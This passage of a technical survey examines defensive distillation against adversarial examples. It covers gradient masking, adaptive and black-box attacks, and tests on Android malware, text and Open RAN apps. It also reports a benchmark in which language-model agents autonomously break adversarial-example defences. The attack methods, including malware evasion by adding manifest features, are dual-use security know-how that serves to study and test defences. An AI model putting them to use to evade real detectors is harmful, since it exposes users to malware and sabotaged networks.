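3. If the class is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original. It keeps the new image if the network misclassifies that too, and otherwise returns to the previous one.
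4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, adjusting the lengths of both steps as it goes, and stops when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to nothing.

The attack follows a random walk along the boundary between the correct class and the wrong ones, and its distance from the original input can only fall. It adjusts the length of its sideways steps according to how often they succeed. Near an almost flat boundary, about half of random sideways steps stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attack shortens them.

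The attack is slow because it does not use gradients. On a large image classifier, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations. An outsider might find it hard to make so many queries unnoticed, although Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer are enough for a change that people can hardly see. The number of queries matters less to a defender testing their own network.

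The Boundary Attack also differs from black-box attacks that estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring the effect on the output probabilities. A distilled network's probabilities are often rounded to exactly 0 and 1, so small changes to the image do not change them and the estimated gradient is also zero. An attacker who relied on these probabilities could do worse than one who used only the predicted class.

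Brendel and colleagues trained ordinary and distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code and attacked them on 1,000 images per dataset, counting any wrong class as a success. They reported the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of input values. The table converts their figures to L2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
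|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | fails | 0.28 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The Boundary Attack found adversarial examples for the distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and these were closer to the originals than FGSM's examples were for the undefended networks. If FGSM had been the only attack tested, distillation would have looked like a complete defence on both datasets. The Boundary Attack was also reasonably strong by the standards of the time. On the undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had median distances of 1.31 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10, and the Boundary Attack did somewhat worse on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10.

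Brendel and colleagues described the distances for ordinary and distilled networks as "fairly similar" and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is fair for MNIST, where the distance rose by 8%. Chen and colleagues' distilled MNIST networks differed from one another by more than that, with no clear relation to temperature. On CIFAR-10, however, the distance rose by about 52%, which means the squared distance that Brendel and colleagues reported more than doubled.

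The increases are close to the 3% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 that Weng and colleagues measured with gradient-based attacks that also accepted any wrong class. Hidden gradients cannot have caused the increase in Brendel and colleagues' experiment, because the Boundary Attack does not use gradients. This is the best evidence so far that distillation made the CIFAR-10 networks somewhat more robust. It is not proof, because the distances are still upper bounds and Brendel and colleagues tested only one distilled network per dataset. The random walk may also have stopped too early more often on the distilled network, for instance if its class boundaries were less regular.

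Even so, the gain is of little practical use as a defence, because changes of this size are still very hard to see.

### Signs of gradient masking

An attacker with full access to a network can ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack such as the Boundary Attack. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack. If a black-box attack does better in an experiment with the same goal and the same budget, the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples, and its failure to find them is not evidence that the network is robust.

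*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this pattern as a strong indication that a defence merely makes gradients useless. It also describes a middle case, in which a model holds up very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box ones, and its apparent robustness is probably part gradient masking and part real improvement. Distillation on CIFAR-10 fits this middle case, although the real improvement is small. On MNIST, nearly all the apparent robustness came from masking.

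Other comparisons between attacks can expose masking by similar reasoning:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, although the second could have taken the same step and stopped.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images, although it could have replaced the whole image.
- Raising the limit does not raise a low success rate, although the larger budget allows many more changes.
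- Random changes within the budget produce adversarial examples where a gradient-based search finds none.

The FGSM results on distilled networks also show the second of these signs. Brendel and colleagues set no limit on the step size and searched for the smallest one at which FGSM would succeed, but it still failed. When a gradient has rounded to zero, it has no sign, so FGSM returns the original image at any step size. The first tests of distillation could not have revealed this, because Papernot and colleagues compared temperatures at a single limit of 112 changed values.

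Masking turned out to be common in later defences too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof, and seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

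- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains an operation without a derivative or because of numerical problems.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence adds randomness when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients result from very deep computations.

Defensive distillation best fits the description of shattered gradients, because its gradients disappear through rounding rather than network depth. Athalye and colleagues say that gradients can be shattered unintentionally.

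Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have often used a list of five such signs as a test for masking. They object that some defences mask gradients without matching the list, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak. They studied defences that add random noise to the network, but the early history of distillation supports the same point. JSMA and FGSM both failed on distilled networks, and the attack results conflicted only when researchers added a third attack that worked differently.

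### Adaptive attacks since 2019

Signs of gradient masking can show that an attack's failure is not evidence of robustness, but the tester must then find an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guide that few defences designed to resist adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security, and therefore advised testers to design attacks for the particular defence.

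By 2020 most designers of defences accepted this advice but found it hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must always be carefully tuned to the defence.

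An adaptive test can still make a defence look robust if it relies on a weak attack. For example, a tester who accounted for distillation by dividing the logits by T, but then ran only FGSM, would have seen the attack fail, although L-BFGS works with the same correction.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls Carlini and colleagues' checklist for testing defences one of the most effective procedures available, but objects that it depends mainly on human experience, so a defence that passes may still not be robust. It also notes that most earlier work tested defences with only a few attacks, usually FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's. In their usual form, FGSM and DeepFool fail on a distilled network, so a tester's verdict could depend on which of the four attacks they chose.

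Software such as AutoAttack can do part of this work by running a fixed set of attacks without tuning. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can also do the part that requires adapting an attack to the defence. In this benchmark, a language model has to break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Some of the defences resemble homework exercises, and others come from real research code. The paper's agent, a program that lets a language model work through a task in many steps, broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

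Carlini and colleagues take the gap between exercises and real defences as a sign that real code is much harder to attack. The stronger model did worse on the exercises and better on the real defences, so results on simplified versions are a poor guide to results on real ones. Tramèr and Carlini worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 paper that had ruled out automation. Their earlier view concerned fixed attack procedures more than programs that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it, so a success rate of 13% to 21% does not quite contradict it. But by March 2025 such programs could already break some real defences on their own.

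A defender learns more from these agents' successes than from their failures. An adversarial example is equally valid whether an agent or a person finds it, and anyone can check it by running the model. An agent that finds nothing may have misunderstood the defence or failed to get the research code to run. In 2025, the better model failed to break four in five real defences.

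## The original authors' later experiments

Until July 2016, the published evidence for defensive distillation came from tests against JSMA. That month, Papernot and McDaniel reported results against FGSM, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. They used the nine-layer MNIST network from the original experiments, set ε to 0.3 and made one adversarial example for each of the 10,000 test images. FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time on the ordinary network. On distilled networks, its success rate fell as the training temperature rose, to less than 1.5% at T = 100. They concluded that distillation protects against FGSM as well as JSMA.

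Papernot and McDaniel do not say whether they counted images that the network already misclassified. If they did, the last 1.5% may consist largely of ordinary errors, and an attack that left every image unchanged would have scored about as well. Carlini and Wagner's copy of the network distilled at T = 100 misclassified 0.9% of clean test images, and the original distilled MNIST networks misclassified at most 1.8%.

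Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On MNIST and notMNIST, the FGSM images made on a distilled network fooled none of their networks, not even the undefended one. The gradients had rounded to zero, so these images were usually identical to the originals. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used FGSM images made on other networks, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often worse.

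On SVHN, FGSM still worked on the distilled network. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can use even a tiny gradient until the computer rounds it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that takes a logit gap of about 104. If distillation at T = 50 multiplies the logits by 50, a gap of just over 2 on an ordinary network becomes large enough. Ordinary networks have a larger gap than that on most MNIST digits, but SVHN's house numbers are harder to read, which may be why fewer of the gradients rounded to zero.

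Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested an alternative that Papernot and colleagues had rejected in 2015 because they expected it to hamper training. It adds the squared size of the gradient of the loss J to the training objective, with a weight λ:

J(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓ J(x, y)‖²

Ross and Doshi-Velez considered only values of λ that kept at least 97% of the network's accuracy on clean images, and found that accuracy usually did not differ much. Their networks resisted FGSM images made on other networks much better than distilled networks did, but still seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. Penalising gradients therefore harmed training less than Papernot and colleagues had feared, at least on these datasets.

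### Why choosing a target restores the gradient

FGSM has a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen class t instead of raising it for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

When Ross and Doshi-Velez used it with the next digit as the target, the gradients of the distilled networks no longer vanished, and these networks became about as vulnerable as the others. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, explained the difference. For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of class i is

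∂J/∂z_i = F_i − y_i

where F_i is the network's probability for class i, and y_i is 1 for the class whose loss the attacker computes and 0 for all others. A distilled network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1. If the attacker computes the loss for the correct class, the derivative is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 for that class and 0 − 0 = 0 for the rest. If the attacker computes it for a target class, the derivative is 0 − 1 = −1 for the target and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class, so the gradient remains usable.

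Katzir and Elovici tested this on a network that was distilled at T = 30 and distinguished only two MNIST digits. Its logits were about 15 times as large as those of an ordinary network. FGSM, JSMA and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, all failed on it. The targeted versions of FGSM and BIM succeeded, as did Carlini and Wagner's attack.

If an untargeted attack's first gradient is zero, taking more steps does not help, because every step leaves the image unchanged. *TEAM* (2020) reports that distillation also stopped DeepFool and a repeated form of FGSM that used momentum and randomly transformed inputs. It reports that distillation barely affected the paper's own attacks, which do not use the softmax gradient. Weng and colleagues' repeated FGSM had reached every target on distilled networks, which fits the zero-gradient explanation because their attack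 was targeted.

Katzir and Elovici had not expected a difference in their experiment, because a network with only two classes has only one possible wrong answer. In exact arithmetic there would have been none. Let c be the correct class and o the other one. The untargeted attack follows the sign of

F_o · ∇ₓ(z_o − z_c)

and the targeted attack follows the sign of

F_c · ∇ₓ(z_o − z_c)

Both probabilities are positive, so without rounding the signs would agree at every pixel and the two attacks would produce the same image. They differ only because the computer rounds F_o to zero while F_c stays close to 1.

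Katzir and Elovici concluded that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. Their conclusion about untargeted attacks holds only for those that follow the gradient of this loss at a temperature of 1. The Boundary Attack fooled distilled networks without aiming for a particular class, and so did FGSM examples made on a substitute network. An attacker who would accept any error can also run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner describe this as the most accurate way to run an untargeted attack.

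Katzir and Elovici also argued that blocking targeted attacks would destroy a network's ability to learn, because these attacks use the same gradient as training. But the two share only the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Training combines it with the derivative of the logits with respect to the weights, while an attack uses their derivative with respect to the pixels. A network whose logits change little when the pixels do would be hard to attack and could still learn. Adversarial training moves networks some way in this direction, so attackers need larger changes to fool them.

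In their original tests, Papernot and colleagues had not attacked a teacher trained at a high temperature. Katzir and Elovici did so in another experiment, training a single network on ordinary hard labels at a high temperature and then setting the temperature to 1 for use. They report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the network was about as accurate and as resilient to attacks as one trained with full defensive distillation. If so, the apparent protection came from the temperature, and the distillation was unnecessary. Because they give no figures, the experiment does not show whether soft labels contributed to the modest real gain on CIFAR-10.

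Katzir and Elovici did not test an attack on divided logits, and their analysis does not explain why FGSM failed on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner had divided the logits by T.

By their formula, FGSM should not have needed the division, because Carlini and Wagner used the targeted version, but they found that its gradients were almost always zero. This may be because of how the software computes the loss. If it computes the target's probability first, a large enough logit gap makes the result zero, and the program cannot recover a useful gradient from it. Computing the loss directly from the logits gives the correct gradient of −1.

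FGSM may still have failed after the division partly because it is generally poor at reaching a chosen class. Even on Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network, it reached only 42% of random targets and none of the hardest ones. But this does not explain why distilled networks did better.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues compared a teacher's soft labels with labels set by a fixed formula, a method usually called label smoothing. They gave the correct digit 0.9 and each of the other nine 0.01, and the JSMA attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

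Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who had seen an early draft of the distillation paper, found that label smoothing partly resisted FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing was enough to stop a simple attack that needs little computation, but not a more powerful one that works in many steps.

The size of the logits could also explain the 86%. A network that reproduces the smoothed labels gives the correct class 90 times the probability of any other, which requires a logit gap of ln 90, or about 4.5. After distillation at T = 100, the gap is often in the hundreds. JSMA therefore had usable gradients on the smoothed network and practically none on the distilled one.

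Distillation and label smoothing thus push the logits in opposite directions. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) treats small logits as a way to imitate adversarial training. Label smoothing keeps the gaps between them small, and logit squeezing, which Kannan and colleagues had introduced in 2018, penalises large logits directly by adding

β ‖Z‖_F

to the training loss, where Z contains the logits for a batch of images, ‖Z‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper reports that these methods, applied aggressively and combined with random noise, can match or even surpass adversarial training on some datasets.

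*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also found that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, smoothing generally helped against FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Smoothing changes only the loss, so it does not lengthen training.

Small logits are no better evidence of robustness than small gradients. Dividing all the logits by 10 makes the squeezing penalty ten times smaller without changing which images are adversarial examples. The rest of the training loss limits how far a network can shrink its logits this way, but reducing the penalty does not require moving the class boundaries away from the images.

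*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) confirmed the doubt about label smoothing. It found that attackers could break smoothed networks by taking larger steps, restarting the attack or starting from different points, and concluded that smoothing does not generally provide real or stable robustness. Each of these changes helps an attack that is stuck near the original image. Dividing the logits by a temperature fixes a different problem, the rounding of gradients in a saturated softmax.

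*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced gradient masking by adding label smoothing to adversarial training. The resulting networks classified clean images well and appeared more robust to PGD. The paper attributes this to the loss becoming smooth around the training images, which left PGD little gradient to follow. It adds that some smoothing helps adversarial training but too much reduces robustness, and that recent leading methods use more smoothing than earlier ones. The PGD results for those recent methods could therefore overstate their robustness.

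### The revised method of 2017

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel were much less optimistic about the original defence. They still considered it successful against FGSM and JSMA, the attacks known at the time, but wrote that attackers could now evade it by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute or by using optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. Papernot and McDaniel attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, meaning that distillation had destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error".

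The revised method keeps the idea of training one network on labels derived from another, but drops the high temperature. Both networks always run at T = 1. It also adds an outlier class, into which the second network can put inputs that look unlike its training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The first network trains on the ordinary hard labels.
2. The defender runs each training image through this network N times with dropout switched on. Dropout removes a random selection of units, so the logits differ from one pass to the next. Their variance measures how uncertain the network is about the image.
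3. The defender gives each image a new label, which divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class. The more uncertain the first network was, the more the outlier class receives.
4. The second network, which has one more output than the first, trains on the new labels with an extra term in its loss.

Dropout is normally used during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani proposed using it after training to estimate uncertainty, and showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which a model averages over many plausible settings of its weights.

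For an image x, the uncertainty is

σ(x) = (1/N) Σ_m Σ_j (z_j^m(x) − z̄_j(x))²

where z_j^m is the logit of class j in pass m and z̄_j is its average over all passes. For example, if two passes through a network with two classes give the logits (5, 1) and (3, 1), the averages are 4 and 1 and the uncertainty is 1.

The new label k(x) then has the following entries:

- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x) / σ_max
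- outlier class: α · σ(x) / σ_max
- every other class: 0

Here σ_max is the largest uncertainty of any training image, and α sets how much weight the uncertainty receives. In the tests α was 0.9. With σ(x) = 1 and σ_max = 4, the outlier class would get 0.225 and the correct class 0.775.

The labels do not depend on the scale of the first network's logits, because multiplying all the logits by 100 would multiply σ(x) and σ_max by the same factor.

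The labels depend heavily on the most uncertain training image, which sets σ_max for all the others. If one unusual image has a very high uncertainty, nearly every other image gets a label close to a hard one. If many images have an uncertainty near the maximum, the method teaches the network to reject them. With α = 0.9, the outlier class receives more probability than the correct class for any training image whose uncertainty exceeds five ninths of σ_max.

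The labels also no longer show which digits resemble each other. A badly written 7 that looks partly like a 1 now gets some probability for "7", some for "outlier" and none for "1". The new defence uses neither the high temperature nor the similarities between classes, on which the two original arguments relied.

The extra term in the loss is meant to protect against very small changes, such as those that Carlini and Wagner's attack finds. The paper prints it as

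−γ · max( max_{j≠l,n} z_j(x) − z_l(x), κ )

where l is the correct class and n the outlier class, with γ = 0.0005 and κ = 40. As printed, the term cannot do this. For a correctly classified image the difference between the logits is negative, so the maximum is always 40 and the term has no effect on training. If a wrong logit were more than 40 ahead, the minus sign would reward the network for increasing the error. Removing the minus sign before γ and putting one before κ gives an expression like Carlini and Wagner's attack loss with the correct class as the target, and this would push the correct logit ahead until it led by 40. That is probably what Papernot and McDaniel meant.

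### How the revised method performed

*Extending Defensive Distillation* tests the method on MNIST with a small convolutional network from a software tutorial. Papernot and McDaniel trained it for 10 epochs (passes over the training data) and used 20 dropout passes to measure uncertainty. The defended network classified 97.28% of clean test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence. It put fewer than 1% of the clean images in the outlier class.

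An adversarial example fails against this defence if the network outputs either the original class or the outlier class. Images in the first group are counted as recovered, and those in the second as detected. Papernot and McDaniel used three white-box attacks: a fast gradient method, JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's attack with the optimiser changed to AdaDelta. Without the defence, the attacks caused errors on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images, respectively.

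The defended network recovered or detected a large share of the examples from the fast gradient method and JSMA when the L2 distance was below 4, but did worse as the changes grew. A distance of 4 is large, since Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack had needed an average of only 1.76 to reach a random target on an undefended MNIST network. Above about 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself, for instance by partly erasing it.

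Carlini and Wagner's attack got past the defence when κ, the minimum lead required of the target class's logit, was set between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel called this an evasion window. They acknowledged the weakness but did not explain why the range was so narrow.

An attacker with full access can choose a value in that range, so even a narrow window is enough. The defence's success outside the window is also hard to interpret. Carlini and Wagner's loss compares the target's logit with the highest of the others, which on this network should include the outlier class. If so, the network assigns any image that reaches the attack's goal to the target class, so that image is neither recovered nor detected. Recovered and detected images would then be those for which the search failed. Because the attack does not limit the size of the change, such failures suggest that the search was too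 short or had poor gradients to follow. If Papernot and McDaniel instead left the outlier class out of the loss, they did not adapt the attack to the defence.

They also varied the defense's settings, using the fast gradient method as the attack. A larger α caught more adversarial examples, but from α = 1 upwards the network rejected more clean images as well. Increasing the number of dropout passes improved the results up to about 20 passes and made little difference beyond that.

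To check for gradient masking, Papernot and McDaniel ran the same three attacks on other networks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the defended one. The other networks had the same architecture and training data, and some had the same defence while others had none. They report error rates comparable to those in the white-box tests, with the transferred examples somewhat more likely to be assigned to the outlier class. They took this as a sign that the revised method was less likely to mask gradients.

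The original method would have failed this check, because transferred examples fooled distilled networks that direct FGSM could not fool. The result is therefore evidence of an improvement. But white-box attacks that did no better than transfer may have been too weak to find the nearest adversarial examples.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack on another outlier class

Grosse, Papernot, McDaniel and others had already used an outlier class in a defence, training a network to put adversarial examples in a separate class. Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt this defence for MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used their L2 attack to make adversarial examples for every training image and trained the network to recognise them.

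The defended network detected 98.5% of new examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for an undefended network, and classified half of the rest correctly. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. To simulate an attacker without access to the defended network, they trained two networks with the defence, each on half of the training data, and made high-confidence examples for one of them. These fooled the other 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for networks without the defence.

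These figures do not apply directly to the revised distillation method, which never trains on adversarial examples and bases its outlier labels on uncertainty. But the attack needed no special technique to defeat Grosse and colleagues' defence. The outlier class only added one more logit that the target class's logit had to exceed, and the revised method's outlier class works the same way.

The same paper also broke a detector by Feinman and colleagues that keeps dropout on while classifying images, so an attacker has to deal with random outputs. The revised method uses dropout only to prepare the training labels, and the deployed network's outputs are not random.

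The results for the revised method come from its designers, who tested one small network on MNIST and called their evaluation preliminary. Carlini and Wagner found that defences are harder to build for CIFAR-10, where an attacker can alter an image's class with much smaller changes. A more informative test would run their L2 attack on the revised network, with the outlier class in the loss and no limit on the distance, and compare the average change with that for an undefended network. In this comparison, Grosse and colleagues' defence, which had a detection rate of 98.5%, increased the average distance by 10%.

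## Tests on malware, text and radio signals

The experiments described so far used images, in which an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Attackers have less freedom with other data. An Android app either requests camera access or does not, and one word cannot be changed gradually into another. Researchers have tested defensive distillation on apps and text, and more recently on measurements from mobile networks.

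### Android malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (June 2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues trained networks, with and without distillation, to recognise malicious Android apps, and attacked both kinds. The paper appeared a month before Carlini and Wagner explained why JSMA had failed on distilled networks.

The data came from DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app has a list of 545,333 ones and zeros that record whether it has features such as a certain permission, function call or web address. The average app has only 48 of these features. The networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and two outputs, benign and malicious. Because malware is rare in the collection, Grosse and colleagues trained three versions of the network, with malware making up 30%, 40% or 50% of each training batch.

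To keep an altered app working, the attacker could only add features, and only in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. An extra line there does not interfere with the rest of the program. The attacker could add at most 20 features per app.

The attack was a version of JSMA. It computes how fast the benign probability would rise with each feature the app lacks, adds the feature with the largest derivative, and repeats until the network outputs "benign" or the attack reaches the limit. It fooled the three undefended networks on 63%, 64% and 69% of the malware they had previously detected.

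With distillation, the attack's success rate dropped to around 40%, and was lowest, at 38.5%, for the network trained with 40% malware. The attack added 14 to 16 features on average, barely more than the 13 to 15 it added without distillation. Accuracy fell from between 96% and 98% to between 93% and 95%, which is below the 95.7% that a program would score on this collection by calling every app benign.

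The attack's success rate counts only malware that the network detected before the attack. This could make distillation look more effective than it is, because a network that misses more malware from the start leaves the attacker fewer and probably harder cases. Grosse and colleagues describe the increase in missed malware with distillation as strong but give its size only in a graph.

For the network trained with 50% malware, false alarms rose from 4% to 6.4% of benign apps, which accounts for about 6.1 percentage points of its overall error rate. If its accuracy was at least 93%, it missed at most about 20% of the unaltered malware. An attack that fooled it on 40% of the rest would then have got at most about 52% of all malware past it, compared with 71% for the undefended network, so distillation did reduce the share that got through.

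### Whether larger logits explain the malware result

Enlarged logits accounted for most of the apparent protection on MNIST, but they are unlikely to explain the malware result, because Grosse and colleagues describe a different training procedure. Papernot and colleagues trained both the teacher and the distilled network at a high temperature. Grosse and colleagues started from their existing classifiers, trained at T = 1, and raised the temperature only to produce the soft labels and train the second network. A network that reproduces such labels at the same temperature ends up with the teacher's ordinary-sized logits.

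Even enlarged logits would have done little against this attack. With two classes, the derivative that it uses is

∂F_b/∂x_j = F_b · F_m · ∂(z_b − z_m)/∂x_j

where b stands for benign, m for malicious and x_j for the feature. The product F_b · F_m is the same for every feature. Multiplying all the logits by 10 shrinks this product but does not change which feature has the largest derivative, so the attack would add the same features in the same order. It would fail only where the computer rounded the product to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that would require the network before rescaling to be about 99.997% certain that an app was malicious.

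The reduction may therefore reflect a real change in the network's class boundary, but it was measured against only one greedy attack, which never removes a feature it has added. In the conference version, *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017), the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might use knowledge of the defence to get around it, but they did not test an attack designed to do so.

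The conference version also gives the temperature, T = 10, and reports that temperatures above 25 badly harmed accuracy, possibly because the teacher was ordinary. If the ordinary teacher's logits for an app differ by 6, it gives the likelier class a probability of 99.8% at T = 1, but only 65% at T = 10 and 56% at T = 25. The training gradient also shrinks roughly as 1/T², so a network trained for the same time learns less from these softer labels. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017), which classifies programs by their behavior when run, also used low temperatures, T = 2 and T = 10.

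### Retraining on adversarial malware

Grosse and colleagues compared distillation with a simple form of adversarial training. They made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples for a trained network, labelled them malicious, mixed them with benign apps and trained the network on the mix for one more epoch.

In the best case, 100 examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67% on the network trained with 30% malware. With 250 examples, the rate rose to as much as 79% on both this network and the one trained with 40% malware. On the remaining network, 250 examples lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

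Even the best case is doubtful, because the paper's earlier results give an attack success rate of 63%, not 73%, for the same kind of network before retraining. If 63% is the right baseline, retraining made the network easier to fool.

In tests by Grosse and colleagues, distillation lowered the attack's success rate by up to 25 percentage points and retraining by at most 6. These figures favor distillation, but the researchers concluded that retraining reduced the rate consistently and that distillation brought a rather small improvement. Their retraining lasted only one extra epoch, which is a very mild form of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training, and Grosse and colleagues recommended trying something similar on malware.

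### News articles and film reviews

In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Soll, Hinz and colleagues tested the defence on two text collections. One contained news articles in four categories (world, entertainment, sports and business), with 16,000 for training and 1,600 for testing. The other contained Amazon film reviews labelled good or bad, with 4,000 for training. A fixed table converted each word into 300 numbers, which a small convolutional network used to classify the text.

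The attack, which Samanta and Mehta had devised, changes whole words. It ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient and works through them from the top:

1. If the word is an adverb, the attack deletes it, since the sentence usually remains grammatical.
2. Otherwise it picks a replacement from a pool of synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class of the training texts.
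3. If the new word is an adverb and the current one an adjective, the attack inserts the new word in front. In all other cases it replaces the current word.

One basketball report's label changed from "sports" to "world" after the attack inserted "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, before "bloody nose". A reader would notice the added word but still recognise the report as sports news.

Soll and colleagues trained distilled networks at four temperatures. The soft labels contributed 90% of the loss and the ordinary labels 10%. The table gives the attack's success rate and the average number of changes per text.

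| Training | News, success (%) | News, changes | Reviews, success (%) | Reviews, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 98.2 | 3.52 | 98.4 | 14.76 |
| T = 10 | 97.6 | 4.47 | 96.1 | 19.29 |
| T = 20 | 98.1 | 4.18 | 96.6 | 18.39 |
| T = 30 | 97.2 | 4.13 | 97.4 | 18.47 |
| T = 40 | 97.8 | 3.94 | 96.6 | 17.31 |

The success rate hardly changed, but it is not very informative here because the attack as described has no limit on the number of changes and can work through the entire text. The average number of changes is more informative. It rose by 12–27% for news and by 17–31% for reviews, though a few texts that needed very many changes raise these averages. The median stayed at 2 for news and rose from 3 to 4 for reviews.

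The increase was largest at T = 10 and smallest at T = 40. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on images, the defence had seemed to improve as the temperature rose.

Distillation also made the classifiers less accurate. Accuracy on news fell from 75.9% to between 72.8% and 74.4%, and on reviews from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%. The loss on reviews is large, given that the attacker had to change only one more word in a typical text.

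Soll and colleagues tested whether adversarial texts made for an undistilled network also fooled distilled networks, counting only texts whose original version the distilled network classified correctly. For news, 32.3% to 33.7% of the adversarial texts fooled the distilled networks, compared with 36.9% for an undistilled network retrained from scratch. For reviews, the figures were 19.9% to 25.3% with distillation and 25.0% without. Most of the texts failed to transfer even to the retrained network, probably because the attack stops as soon as the class changes. Distillation lowered the rate a little further in most cases but did not prevent transfer.

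Soll and colleagues suggest that distillation failed because the attack uses the gradient only to rank words. Unlike FGSM, an attack on words can continue even with a poor ranking, though it may need more changes.

Another possible explanation is the training procedure. Like Grosse and colleagues, they describe training the teacher in the ordinary way and using a higher temperature only for the soft labels and the second network. If their code follows this description, the distilled networks had logits of ordinary size and no hidden gradients to obstruct the attack. Measuring the logits would show which explanation is right. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about a text classifier whose teacher also trained at a high temperature.

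### Radio signals in mobile networks

Open RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment from different suppliers and run other companies' apps on the network's controllers. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked two kinds of app that use neural networks.

One app detects jamming by classifying spectrograms, which are pictures of a radio signal's strength at different frequencies over time. The radio network adjusts its transmissions based on the result. The researchers recorded 3,000 colour spectrograms of 128 × 128 pixels, half of them with interference, and the app classified them with a small convolutional network. The other app saves power by switching cells on and off according to how busy they are. It chooses among six actions and learned from 40 days of data from a real city network.

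In the attack, a malicious app on the same controller can read and alter the data that its neighbours use, but cannot look inside their models. It proceeds in three steps:

1. The attacker records the inputs to the victim's model and the class that the model outputs for each.
2. Several networks of different designs train on these records. The attacker keeps the one that agrees most often with the victim on records held back from training.
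3. On this surrogate, the attacker computes a single perturbation to add to every input. The algorithm goes through the recorded inputs, and wherever the current perturbation fails to change the surrogate's answer, it adds the smallest further change that does. After each addition it shrinks the total back within the limit ε.

The attacker uses one perturbation for all inputs because there is no time to compute a new one for each. The controller has to react within a second, but FGSM took four seconds per spectrogram on the best surrogate, a DenseNet. The DenseNet's output matched the undefended jamming detector's on 99.6% of inputs. At ε = 0.5, the perturbation computed on the DenseNet reduced the detector's accuracy to 37.3%, which is worse than guessing.

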